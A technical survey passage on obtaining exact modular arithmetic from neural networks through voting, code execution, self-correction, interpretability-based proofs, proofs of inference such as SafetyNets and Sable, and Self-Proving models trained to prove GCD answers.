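In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) also kept each step short, and added voting. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

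For every move, they made new calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. It saw only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current positions, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system kept asking until one answer had k more votes than any other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Then the right answer wins with probability

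1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Short replies were wrong about once in 1,000 times. At that rate, the formula gives:

| Required lead k | Wrong decisions per step | Chance of any error in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 65% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% |

Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and their system made every move correctly, using more than three million calls. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer runs would need only a few more votes per step.

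Voting works here because the steps are small. With one error in 1,000 steps, a model that wrote 10,000 moves at once would get them all right about once in 22,000 attempts, so a vote would almost never include two correct copies to outvote the rest. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model itself split multiplication problems into simpler parts. With enough votes, it got all the problems with two five-digit numbers right, and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

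Computing the sum-check prover's 12.6 million field operations would be a similar task. If a model had the same 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each operation wrong, requiring a lead of three votes for each answer would reduce the chance of any error in the whole computation to 1.3%. This would take about 38 million model calls.

### What voting assumes

These calculations assume that every step is about equally hard. An average error rate of 1 in 1,000 could also mean that the model always fails on one step in 1,000 and never on the others. Voting would then correct none of the errors, and about 1,000 of the million moves would be wrong.

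For voting to work, the right answer on each step must be more likely than any particular wrong one. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has the other 60%, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right one only 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten lowers that to less than 2%. Voting also doesn't help a network that always gives the same answer to the same input.

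Meyerson and colleagues checked this assumption by running 10,000 random steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. Most errors therefore probably didn't come from steps the model always gets wrong, but a test of this size could easily miss a few very hard steps among a million. In the full run, when they accepted very long or badly formatted replies, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding both kinds of reply removed some of these repeated errors.

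One step still needed 18 votes. In sample replies for that step's two wrong candidates, the model mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one.

Errors in arithmetic can have a pattern too. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the digit had the correct parity (odd or even) in 93% of cases, compared with 44% for random wrong digits. The wrong digit was therefore usually one of four possibilities rather than nine, so wrong votes could agree more often. But Bolton and colleagues recorded only one answer per problem, without random sampling, so we don't know whether the model would repeat the same mistake.

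Sinha and colleagues found that voting barely helped Gemma3, a 12-billion-parameter model. A likely reason is that the model generated every vote in a turn from the same conversation, including its earlier mistakes.

A reliable check is better than a vote because only one of many attempts has to be right. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a small transformer that simplifies expressions modulo 11 step by step with such a check. The transformer proposes 16 candidates for the next step, and a checker accepts one that agrees with the true solution. If none does, the program removes the previous step and tries another. If each candidate independently had a 20% chance of being right, at least one of the 16 would be right 97% of the time.

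However, the checker in that experiment has access to the true solution. For a single addition or multiplication, checking the answer usually means repeating the calculation. Division is an exception because finding an inverse takes many operations, while checking it takes only one multiplication.

### Leaving the arithmetic to code

If a model writes a program and ordinary software runs it, the calculation is exact, and the model can go wrong only before or after it. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) compares programs with written steps on word problems. Three copies of Qwen3-8B trained on the same 1,353 questions. One learned to answer with written steps, one with Python programs, and one with programs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. As the number of operations rose from two to six, accuracy with written steps fell from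 69% to 11%, while accuracy with either kind of program stayed at 86% or more.

The remaining errors come from several places:

- **The model doesn't use the tool, or copies its answer incorrectly.** Bie and colleagues saw both with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although code execution made it much more accurate.
- **The model doesn't notice that it needs exact arithmetic.** When Mohsenvand gave Qwen3.5-0.8B four examples of how to call the worksheet, it did so in 81% of the cases that required it. Further training raised this to 99%.
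- **The model sets up the wrong calculation.** Even after that training, it did so for about 7% of new word problems.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* makes the same point in general terms: tools relocate the difficulty to the translation from question to program.

Programs for modular arithmetic are prone to some specific mistakes. In Python and C, `5^3` means bitwise XOR and gives 6, not 125. The expression `-3 % 7` gives 4 in Python but −3 in C. The product of two remainders modulo a 61-bit prime usually doesn't fit into 64 bits, so a C program that uses 64-bit integers drops the leading bits without warning. A program with one of these mistakes gives a wrong answer every time the affected case comes up, and asking the model for another program may well produce the same mistake.

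Still, a model that writes code has to write a correct multiplication routine only once, because a sum-check prover can use that routine for all its millions of products. The network's own accuracy at arithmetic then no longer matters. People can read the routine, test it on difficult cases, or prove it correct before relying on it.

### Self-correction

A method called self-correction can also make a faulty program reliable without inspecting its internals or replacing it. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed the method around 1990, and Richard Lipton found it independently. As *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) recounts, they showed that for certain functions, a program that is right on most inputs can be turned into one that is right on every input with high probability.

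The functions must be random self-reducible, meaning that one can compute the value at any input from the values at random inputs. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) gives the simplest example, a program P that should return its input x unchanged. One picks a random r and computes P(x + r) − P(r) instead of P(x). The inputs x + r and r are each uniformly random, whatever x is, so this method can still give the right answer for an x on which P always fails.

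For multiplication in a finite field, one picks two random elements r and s and writes x as (x − r) + r and y as (y − s) + s. Multiplying out gives

xy = (x − r)(y − s) + r(y − s) + (x − r)s + rs

The program computes the four products, and exact software adds them up. To multiply 6 by 4 modulo 7 with r = 2 and s = 5, one needs x − r = 4 and y − s = 6. The four products are:

- 4 × 6 = 24 = 3
- 2 × 6 = 12 = 5
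- 4 × 5 = 20 = 6
- 2 × 5 = 10 = 3

They add up to 17 = 3, which is right, since 6 × 4 = 24 = 3.

Each of the four pairs is uniformly random, because r and s are. The pairs are related to one another, but this doesn't matter for the following bound. If the program errs on 1% of all pairs, each of the four answers is wrong with probability 1%, so at least one is wrong with probability at most 4%. This holds for every x and y. One then repeats the procedure with new values of r and s and takes the majority. The repetitions are independent, so the chance that the majority is wrong falls quickly:

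| Votes | Program calls | Chance of a wrong result, 1% errors | Chance of a wrong result, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | at most 4% | at most 20% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.06% | 5.8% |
| 15 | 60 | 3 in 10⁸ | 0.4% |
| 25 | 100 | 2 in 10¹² | 0.04% |

With 25 votes and 1% errors, all 8.4 million multiplications of the sum-check prover would be right with a probability of at least 99.998%. The guarantee ends at an error rate of 12.5%, where each vote may be wrong half the time. (If wrong votes rarely agree, the most common answer can still be right at higher error rates.)

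Asking a model for the same difficult product 25 times helps only if the model usually gets that product right. Self-correction avoids this main weakness of ordinary voting because it uses different, random products for each vote. The random choice of r and s makes the votes independent, so the method works even for a network that always gives the same answer to the same question. It also protects against an opponent who chooses x and y, as long as the opponent can't predict r and s or change the program.

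It also needs little testing. By the 3/n rule, 300 random products without a mistake give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and about 1,400 raise that confidence to 99.9999%. Testing a network directly for an error rate of 2 in 10¹² would take more than 10¹² tests.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also gave tests for programs whose correct answers nobody knows. For example, if a function f should multiply its input by a fixed constant, one can check whether f(x + y) equals f(x) + f(y) at random points. Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003) describes how to correct a program that passes such a test, with a chosen level of confidence in both the test and the correction. For a network that does ordinary field arithmetic, exact software can supply the right answers, so a simple random test is enough.

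### The same method for polynomials

Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues (1991), in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions*, took up the case of polynomials. Suppose a program P should compute a polynomial f of total degree d, in any number of variables, over a prime field with more than d + 1 elements. To find f(x), one picks a random point h and asks for the values at

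x + h, x + 2h, …, x + (d + 1)h

These points lie on a line through x, and each is uniformly random. Along the line, f is a polynomial of degree at most d in t, the multiplier of h. Its values at the d + 1 points determine it, and its value at t = 0 is f(x). If P is wrong on a fraction e of all inputs, one such vote is wrong with probability at most (d + 1)e.

Multiplication is itself a polynomial of degree 2 in x and y, so three questions are enough instead of four. For any polynomial of degree 2,

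f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3)

To multiply 6 by 4 modulo 7 along the direction (1, 2), one queries the products at (0, 6), (1, 1) and (2, 3), which are 0, 1 and 6. Combining them gives 3 × 0 − 3 × 1 + 6 = 3, as before.

The method needs more questions per vote as the polynomial's degree rises. A polynomial with 20 variables and degree 3 in each can have a total degree of 60, which would require 61 questions per vote. With a 1% error rate, the bound is then 61%, too high to guarantee a correct answer.

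Asking more questions solves this. With 183 points on the line, at most one polynomial of degree 60 can agree with 122 or more of the answers, because any two that did would agree with each other at 61 or more points and so be identical. Standard methods for decoding error-correcting codes find this polynomial if at most 61 answers are wrong. On average fewer than two are wrong, so the chance of 62 or more wrong answers is at most 3%.

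### Why it doesn't help much with field arithmetic

Self-correction itself needs some exact arithmetic, which makes it pointless for simple operations. Kikuchi and colleagues' network added 64 terms modulo 257 with 81.1% accuracy. One could correct it by adding a random number to each term, having the network compute the new sum, and subtracting the network's answer for the random numbers alone. Each repetition would give one vote, wrong at most 38% of the time, so the majority of enough votes would almost always be right. But changing the terms takes 64 exact additions per vote, while adding the original terms directly takes only 63.

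Repeated queries to a faulty adder can sometimes produce a reliable sum without any exact addition. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) considers a program that adds and subtracts modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, one picks a random u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Repeating this and taking the majority answer makes the chance of an error fall exponentially with the number of repetitions.

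This works because the example assumes the errors are scattered at random. The last addition always has the same right answer, x + y, whatever u is. If a network fails on all pairs with that sum, no choice of u will help. Trained networks can make such errors. For example, the early version of Africa and colleagues' model, whose task was exponentiation rather than addition, always answered 19 when the right answer was 91.

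For multiplication, self-correction gains little, although its exact steps are easier than multiplication itself. Each vote with four products takes five exact additions or subtractions, so 25 votes take 125. Ordinary software can multiply two numbers modulo a 31-bit prime by repeated doubling and adding, with at most about 60 additions and no network. For a 255-bit prime, this takes up to about 500 additions, so the wrapper would save some of them but would need 100 network calls. Self-correction is more useful for functions that are much harder to compute than their degree suggests. Lipton's example was the permanent of a matrix, a relative of the determinant. For an n × n matrix, it is a polynomial of degree n, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute it.

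The network must also be accurate on uniformly random inputs. Modulo a 31-bit prime, only about one remainder in two million is below 1,000, so accuracy on small numbers does almost nothing to meet this requirement. Self-correction also makes easy questions harder, since it replaces 2 × 2 with four products of random numbers that are each about ten digits long.

Nobody seems to have tested self-correction on a trained arithmetic network. *Learning Randomized Reductions* presents an automatic search for formulas like the one for xy, which experts previously had to derive by hand. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* studies whether the same idea can remove backdoors, which are hidden faults planted by an attacker, without first finding them. Small networks already multiply perfectly modulo primes around 100, so they don't need correction. For large primes, no published network seems to reach the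 87.5% accuracy on random pairs that the guarantee requires. Current language models may well reach it for ten-digit numbers, given their perfect scores on ordinary products of that length. But each corrected multiplication would take 100 calls to the model, and the same model could write a one-line program to do the calculation.

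## What can be proved about a trained network?

Tests on random inputs can show that a network rarely errs, but only a proof can show that it never does. A proof can establish that the network's answers are correct, or that a server reporting an answer actually ran the network it claims to have run. Neither implies the other. A server can prove that it ran a network that adds badly, and a proof that a network is always correct doesn't help if the server secretly runs a different one that needs less compute.

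### Checking every input

The simplest way to prove that a network is right is to run it on every possible input, which is easy for the 12,769 pairs modulo 113. All 151 networks in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) were trained long enough to get all 3,481 pairs modulo 59 right. Modulo the 31-bit KoalaBear prime there are 4.5 × 10¹⁸ pairs, and checking a million per second would take about 144,000 years, or about half that if a + b = b + a is used to skip repeated pairs.

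A network that handles a few digits at a time can be checked on every possible input, even when the full numbers are large. The model in Mohsenvand's worksheet system gets all 2,446 of its possible inputs right, up from 12 before training, and checking them takes 3.5 minutes on a laptop. A theorem proved in Lean extends this result to numbers of any length.

The theorem assumes that the program around the model lays out the digits correctly and never gives the model an input outside the list. That program is ordinary code, which Mohsenvand tested but did not verify in Lean. It includes procedures for long multiplication and division with remainder, so the system could in principle multiply modulo a 255-bit prime. Multiplying two numbers of that size involves 5,929 pairs of digits. At two to three steps per pair and about 0.1 seconds per step, the multiplication alone would take roughly 20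 to 30 minutes.

The same reasoning would apply to a running total modulo a small q. If a recurrent network rounds its state to a single remainder after each step, checking all q² combinations of remainder and next term can prove it correct on sums of every length. Without the rounding, the state can drift, and the number of cases to check is no longer small.

### Proofs shorter than a full check

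When a full check takes too much computation, knowledge of the network's internal algorithm can replace some of the runs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points and wrote 102 proof strategies. Each strategy computes a number from the network's weights and includes a theorem guaranteeing that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy.

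These networks find the largest number with an attention step that gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies whatever received the most weight. One proof strategy uses this structure to consider at most three different numbers at a time. For example, the network is right on the input 50, 12, 31, 8 if it is right on all inputs that contain 50, end in 8 and otherwise use at most one of the numbers 12 and 31. The number of cases is therefore on the order of 64³, however long the input is.

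Cheaper strategies consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about everything else. These are the averages over all 151 networks:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

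The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it establishes is less than five percentage points lower. The advantage grows with input length. For finding the largest of 20 numbers, a full check would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the second method proved an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

A proved accuracy of 95% is still far from exactness, but it is more useful than a measured one because the proof goes through the inputs in groups and so shows which inputs it covers. The network answers those correctly even if an adversary chose them, and ordinary software could handle the rest. The shortcut would not carry over directly to modular sums, because it depends on the smaller numbers hardly mattering when finding a maximum, and every term of a modular sum changes the answer.

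The biggest obstacle to shorter proofs is unexplained noise. The attention scores in these networks come from a product of several matrices, and one simple pattern in that product is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the whole product with this pattern barely lowers accuracy. But computing the product takes a lot of computation, so Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix separately. Each simplification leaves a small error, and a proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proved accuracy useless. In the real network the errors mostly don't build up, but nobody has a short argument for why. Deeper networks have more places where such errors can combine, so this problem probably gets worse with size.

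### The same method on modular addition

Yip and colleagues took on the part of modular-addition networks that earlier explanations had treated as a black box, the perceptron layer. They studied the Pizza type, in which this layer has to turn a wave with the angle k(a + b)/2 into one with the angle k(a + b), where k now includes the factor 2π/p. They found that the layer approximates an integral:

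∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here φ runs once around the circle, and c is a candidate answer. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. The trained weights closely match the formula, since each neuron's output shift is almost exactly twice its input shift, as required.

This lets us bound the layer's error without running any sums. The curve is never steeper than 2, so the widths of the rectangles limit how far their total area can differ from the integral. The amount of computation grows with the number of neurons and with p, instead of p². For the main network's four frequencies, the upper bounds on the relative error range from 0.48 to 0.70, while the true errors, which Yip and colleagues measured by running every input, range from 0.03 to 0.05.

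These proved limits apply to the error in the waves. They don't directly give an accuracy, and they are too loose to prove the answers correct. If the four waves had equal weight, the right answer would lead the best wrong one by about 2.1, but errors as large as the limits allow could close a gap of about 2.8. The explanation also doesn't fit every network, since the input and output frequencies matched for all neurons in only 100 of the 151.

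Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, proved accuracies for networks trained on a relative of modular addition, combining permutations of five objects. This task has 120 elements and 14,400 pairs. The proof first builds an idealized network that follows the proposed algorithm exactly. Because of its symmetry, the idealized network scores the right answer above the others by the same margin for every pair, so a single run is enough to find that margin. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than that distance, the real network's answer must be right.

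A full check took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that all 100 networks were perfectly accurate. The shorter proof took 0.75 seconds. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave a bound of zero for about half, and the average bound was 50.4%. Many of the failures were informative because those networks deviated from the proposed algorithm. Bounds based on an older explanation of the networks were zero for all 100.

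At this size there is little practical reason to prefer the shorter proof. At 31 bits there would be, but the computation the shorter proof requires grows with the square of the number of elements, so it is still infeasible. The linear-time bound of Yip and colleagues would be feasible at that size if someone could make it tight enough.

### Proofs for every size

Some networks pass only yes-or-no bits between their steps, and for these a finite check can cover inputs of unlimited size. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained such networks, called blocks, to answer questions like "is X an ancestor of Y?" from a list of statements about parents and children. A language model reads the statements, and the block chains them together. The block keeps three bits for every pair of names and updates them in a loop. The blocks were trained on lists of up to 16 statements. Those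 built on the largest language model, which had 7 billion parameters, then answered every test question correctly on lists of up to 1,000.

Each update depends only on the bits already set and a few facts about the input, so a trained block is equivalent to a finite table. Two checks on this table determine whether the block is correct at every size.

- **It never gives a false yes.** If the true answer is no, the people in the list fall into two groups: X with all of X's descendants, and everyone else, including Y. Every such list maps onto one small template with a few representatives of each group. Bits only ever turn on, and extra bits never turn a yes into a no. A block that answers no on the template therefore answers no on every list of this kind.
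- **It finds every true yes in time.** When two halves of a chain of parents meet, one more loop has to produce the same bits for the whole chain. If the table guarantees this, the block's reach doubles with each loop, and chains of any length follow by induction.

Of 28 training runs, 23 produced a block that had learned the task, and Mohsenvand proved that all 23 blocks are correct at every size. Lean also checked the proofs for nine of them. The blocks from the other five runs failed the checks. One of these had learned to follow chains one link at a time, so it needed two loops per statement. It got all 3,000 random test lists right when it could run until nothing changed, but its loop limit is too low for longer chains.

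The proofs assume that the family relations contain no cycles and that each statement and question names two different people. They also assume that the input bits are correct, which depends on the language model. The 7-billion-parameter reader misread 2 of 24,192 test sentences. The proofs also rely on an ordinary program, outside Lean, to extract the table from the weights. Some table entries are close to flipping, the closest by a margin of only 0.0006. For the blocks with Lean proofs, Mohsenvand confirmed that the entries are the same in single, double and 50-digit precision.

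This kind of layer is poorly suited to modular arithmetic. Mohsenvand shows that, without information about the order of its inputs, no choice of weights lets it decide whether a system of equations modulo 2, each with three variables, has a solution. A recurrent network for addition, which Mohsenvand cites, is more relevant and has been proved correct in Lean for inputs of every length. During training, this network received the correct carry after every step. A version that received feedback only after the last step has not been proved correct.

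### Weights set by hand

Proofs are much easier for someone who also chooses the weights. Two-term addition modulo q needs only three ReLU neurons:

(a + b) mod q = ReLU(a + b) − q · ReLU(a + b − q + 1) + q · ReLU(a + b − q)

If the total is below q, the last two terms are zero. Otherwise the two ReLUs differ by exactly 1, so the formula subtracts q once. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, it gives 9 − 7 × 3 + 7 × 2 = 2. The argument covers every a, b and q, so no training or testing is necessary.

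Networks can do larger calculations by copying the logic circuits used in ordinary processors. For two bits x and y, ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only if both are 1, and x + y − 2 · ReLU(x + y − 1) is their XOR. Enough copies of these two operations can be combined to multiply in any finite field, and a compiler could produce the weights from a program. If the compiler is correct, the network is as exact as the circuit it copies. But its weights are not learned, and it is slower than the original program, so it is useful mainly as an exact part of a larger learned system.

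Hand-set weights can also fail if attention doesn't favor the best-scoring candidates strongly enough. Mohsenvand built an attention layer by hand for the card game SET, in which the layer has to find two cards on the table that complete a valid triple with a third. The layer spreads its attention over all candidate pairs, and a temperature setting controls how strongly it favors the best-scoring ones. With the temperature tuned for 8 cards, the layer began to make mistakes at 48 cards. With the temperature tuned for 32, mistakes began at 256. The same weights made no mistakes at any size when the layer kept only the best-scoring pairs.

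### What rounding does to a guarantee

Most proofs about networks treat the weights and activations as real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Gross and colleagues explain how to account for the difference, by bounding it and subtracting it from the proved accuracy, but leave this for future work. Wu and colleagues also leave out rounding errors.

In the formula for addition above, the products can be almost as large as q², but single precision represents every whole number only up to 2²⁴. The proof therefore holds in single precision only for q up to 4,096. An extra layer avoids these large products by subtracting one ReLU from the other before multiplying by q. All values then stay below 2q, so double precision easily handles a 31-bit modulus.

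A trained network can also give different results for the same input on different runs. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 0 if the computer works from left to right, because rounding discards the 1. If it subtracts the two large numbers first, the result is 1. Solberg notes that a network's results depend on the order of its additions, the software that performs them and how many requests the processor handles at once. In a language model, one different token can change all the text after it.

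A guarantee can survive small shifts in the scores if the right answer always leads by enough. If its score leads every other by at least m, the answer stays the same as long as every score moves by less than m/2. In Mohsenvand's worksheet system, the smallest lead on the laptop was 3.02, so the check tolerates any shift below 1.51. Processing several inputs together shifted scores by up to 1.09, which is within the limit, but that figure comes from random groupings of inputs and is not a proved maximum.

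Larger changes to the software can break the guarantee. Storing an earlier version's weights at 4-bit precision turned some leads of 9.4 into deficits of 8.9. A full check therefore applies only to one set of files on one kind of device. On a new graphics processor, the system by default repeats only the 10% of checks with the smallest leads.

Integers add up to the same total in any order, as long as they don't overflow, so a network that uses only integers gives identical answers on every machine.

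### Proving that a server ran the network

A customer who sends a question to a hosted model can't see which network answered it, and the provider could save money by running a smaller one. A proof of inference, or of running a trained network, lets the server show that the named network produces the reported output for that input.

Ghodsi and colleagues built an early system of this kind, SafetyNets, for small image and speech networks. After the server sends its result, the sum-check protocol works backward through the layers. It reduces a claim about each layer's output to a claim about its input, until it reaches the original input, which the customer already has. Checking the result this way took the customer 8 to 80 times less time than running the network. Producing the proof added less than 5% to the server's work, and the two sides exchanged less than 8 kilobytes.

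The low overhead depends on a restricted kind of network. The protocol handles only additions and multiplications in a finite field, so the neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Weights and inputs, which are normally decimal fractions, have to be scaled up and rounded to integers. All values must also stay between −(p − 1)/2 and (p − 1)/2, or they wrap around. This is hard because squaring can double a value's length in bits. A 20-bit value can reach 40 bits after one squaring and 80 after two, and 80 bits is too long for the 61-bit prime that SafetyNets uses, so the designers have to choose the prime and the scaling together.

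Solberg's system, Sable, does the same for large language models. A proof needs a function with only one correct output, which floating-point inference doesn't provide, so Sable replaces the published model with an integer version. It rounds the inputs of matrix products to 8 bits and looks up more complicated functions in tables. An agreed seed determines the random choice of each token. One proof covers every token of a reply and the decision to stop.

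With a 31-bit prime, Sable needs its bounds to guard against wrap-around, because a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹ and a total in the attention step can reach 2³⁰.

On one graphics processor, Solberg measured these times for 4,096 tokens:

| Model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 121.8 s |
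| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion, about 3 billion active per token | 84.7 s |

Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model, and a request of this length costs about 6.4 cents. The proof for the first model is 135 MiB. It also reveals some information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal enough to expose a secret model, so Solberg recommends the system for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a concurrent system from Anthropic, keeps the weights hidden. Solberg reports that its proofs are about 19 MB per request and that Lean has checked the security of its protocol, but not the programs that implement it.

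The integer model is also slightly worse than the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions have the same most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The loss is smaller on tasks, where the integer versions of both Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and on grade-school math problems.

These proofs don't show whether the network's answer is correct. The image network of Ghodsi and colleagues recognizes 99.4% of handwritten digits, and the server can produce a valid proof for each of the 0.6% it gets wrong. If a language model wrongly states that 6 × 4 is 4 modulo 7, Sable can prove that the model produced this answer.

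Guaranteeing a right answer from an untrusted server would require both kinds of proof for the same integer network. For field arithmetic, that is far more work than proving the calculation directly. Sable's record of a 16,384-token run of Qwen2.5-32B contains about 6 × 10¹¹ field elements, or about 37 million per token. A direct proof of one multiplication in the protocol's own field involves three field elements, the two factors and their product.

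## How well do networks do when trained to prove their answers?

A proof of inference shows which network produced an answer, but not whether the answer is right. Researchers can also train a network to give a proof of correctness with each answer, and use an exact program to check the proof. The program never accepts a wrong answer, however bad the network is. In a small experiment on whole numbers, networks trained this way proved up to 96% of their answers.

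### A trained prover and a fixed verifier

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a network trained to prove its answers a Self-Proving model. (The NeurIPS version is titled *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025).) The network receives an input, commits to an output, and then answers a verifier's questions about that output. The verifier is an ordinary program that people write for one task and prove to be complete and sound.

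Soundness is a worst-case guarantee, with a small error probability s that holds for every input and every prover. The network's own success is only an average-case quantity, its verifiability β, which is the probability that the verifier accepts its output on a random input. Together they give a bound on accuracy:

share of correct outputs ≥ β − s

The bound holds because the verifier rarely accepts a wrong answer. Paradise (2026) leaves the proof as an exercise in *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT.

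If a network is 99% accurate, a user can't tell whether a particular answer is among the wrong 1%. When a sound verifier accepts an answer, the user has good reason to trust that specific answer. After a rejection, the user can ask again or compute the answer another way.

Training a network to prove its answers is only worthwhile if checking an answer takes less work than computing it, which rules out a single field multiplication. Amit and colleagues therefore chose a task whose answers take little work to check.

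### Proving a greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. Suppose a network claims that it is 53 for 212 and 159. Its proof consists of two more whole numbers, called Bézout coefficients, which here are 1 and −1. The verifier checks that

- 53 divides both numbers, which it does, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53
- 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

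The divisions show that 53 is a common divisor. The equation shows that there is no larger one, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53.

Every false claim fails the check, whatever coefficients the prover sends, so the soundness error is zero. If the prover claims 51, the division test fails because 51 doesn't divide 212. If it claims 1, the divisions work, but every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no coefficients can give 1. The check takes two multiplications, one addition and two divisions.

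### The experiment

Amit and colleagues compared three ways of training transformers to prove their answers. They trained models with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of integers up to 10,000, drawn log-uniformly, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

In transcript learning, ordinary software produces records of accepted proofs. Each record contains the two numbers, their greatest common divisor and the coefficients. The network learns to generate the rest of the record from the two numbers, one token at a time.

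Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback needs no such records. The network writes its own proofs, the verifier checks them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. This works only if the network already succeeds some of the time, so Amit and colleagues started with a network that had already been trained somewhat by transcript learning.

Annotated transcripts add intermediate steps from the extended Euclidean algorithm, the standard method for finding the coefficients. The network writes these steps before the proof, and a simple program removes them before the verifier sees it. For 46 and 39, the algorithm divides repeatedly and keeps track of the multiple of 46 in each remainder:

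| Remainder | 46 | 39 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of 46 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −5 | 6 | −11 |

Each column is computed from the two before it. For example, 39 − 5 × 7 = 4, and the same step on the coefficients gives 0 − 5 × 1 = −5. The last column gives −11 as the coefficient of 46, so 1 = −11 × 46 + 13 × 39.

| Training | Result on 1,000 test pairs |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% correct, without proofs |
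| Transcripts | 60.3% proved |
| Some transcripts, then verifier feedback | 78.3% proved |
| Annotated transcripts | 96.0% proved |

(For verifier feedback, the text of the paper gives 79.3% instead of 78.3%, and it puts the starting network at 40% in one place and 48% in another.)

Verifier feedback was the slowest method, taking four million training steps and 34 days on one graphics processor. Each run with annotated transcripts took about 75 minutes on the same machine. But Amit and colleagues note that closely related methods, known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, have since become widely used to train language models.

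The annotations covered only a fixed number of steps, so a network that had learned only to carry out the written steps would fail on every pair that needs more. The trained networks did better than that at every cutoff Amit and colleagues tried, so they had learned to complete at least some of the remaining calculation internally.

### Why proving is harder than answering

A network that always gave 1 as the greatest common divisor would be right for about two thirds of pairs drawn this way. No such shortcut exists for the coefficients. For example, changing 46 to 47 leaves the greatest common divisor with 39 at 1 but changes the coefficients from −11 and 13 to 5 and −6.

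Finding a coefficient is also a modular arithmetic problem. Since −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1, the number −11 is the inverse of 46 modulo 39. When the second number is prime, the same calculation performs division in a finite field. For example, −2 × 3 + 1 × 7 = 1, so the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is −2, or equivalently 5. The proving network therefore has to compute a modular inverse exactly, with a modulus that changes from one input to the next.

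If the network trained on plain transcripts was as accurate as the one trained on answers alone, nearly all of its rejected outputs were correct answers with bad proofs. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates correctness from checkability for this kind of reason. A model can answer correctly without being able to prove it, or get some problems wrong while giving sound proofs for the others.

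The number base also affects proving. Amit and colleagues wrote their numbers in base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, so the last digit alone shows whether a number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. They were following François Charton's earlier finding that transformers learn common divisors built from the prime factors of the base. To test how the base affects proofs, they trained networks in 68 bases with one to four different prime factors. Verifiability was higher in bases with more prime factors, but only by a few percentage points. They attribute the small difference to the smaller amount of training data in this test. Another possible reason is that the last digit helps to find the divisor but gives little information about the coefficients.

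The experiment shows that training can produce a good prover for one small task. The prover itself has no practical use, because the Euclidean algorithm never fails and needs fewer than 20 divisions for numbers of this size.

### Has anyone trained a sum-check prover?

The verifier in this experiment receives a single message, sends no random challenges, and checks equations between ordinary integers. Nobody seems to have trained a network as a sum-check prover, although such a network would fit the definition of a Self-Proving model.

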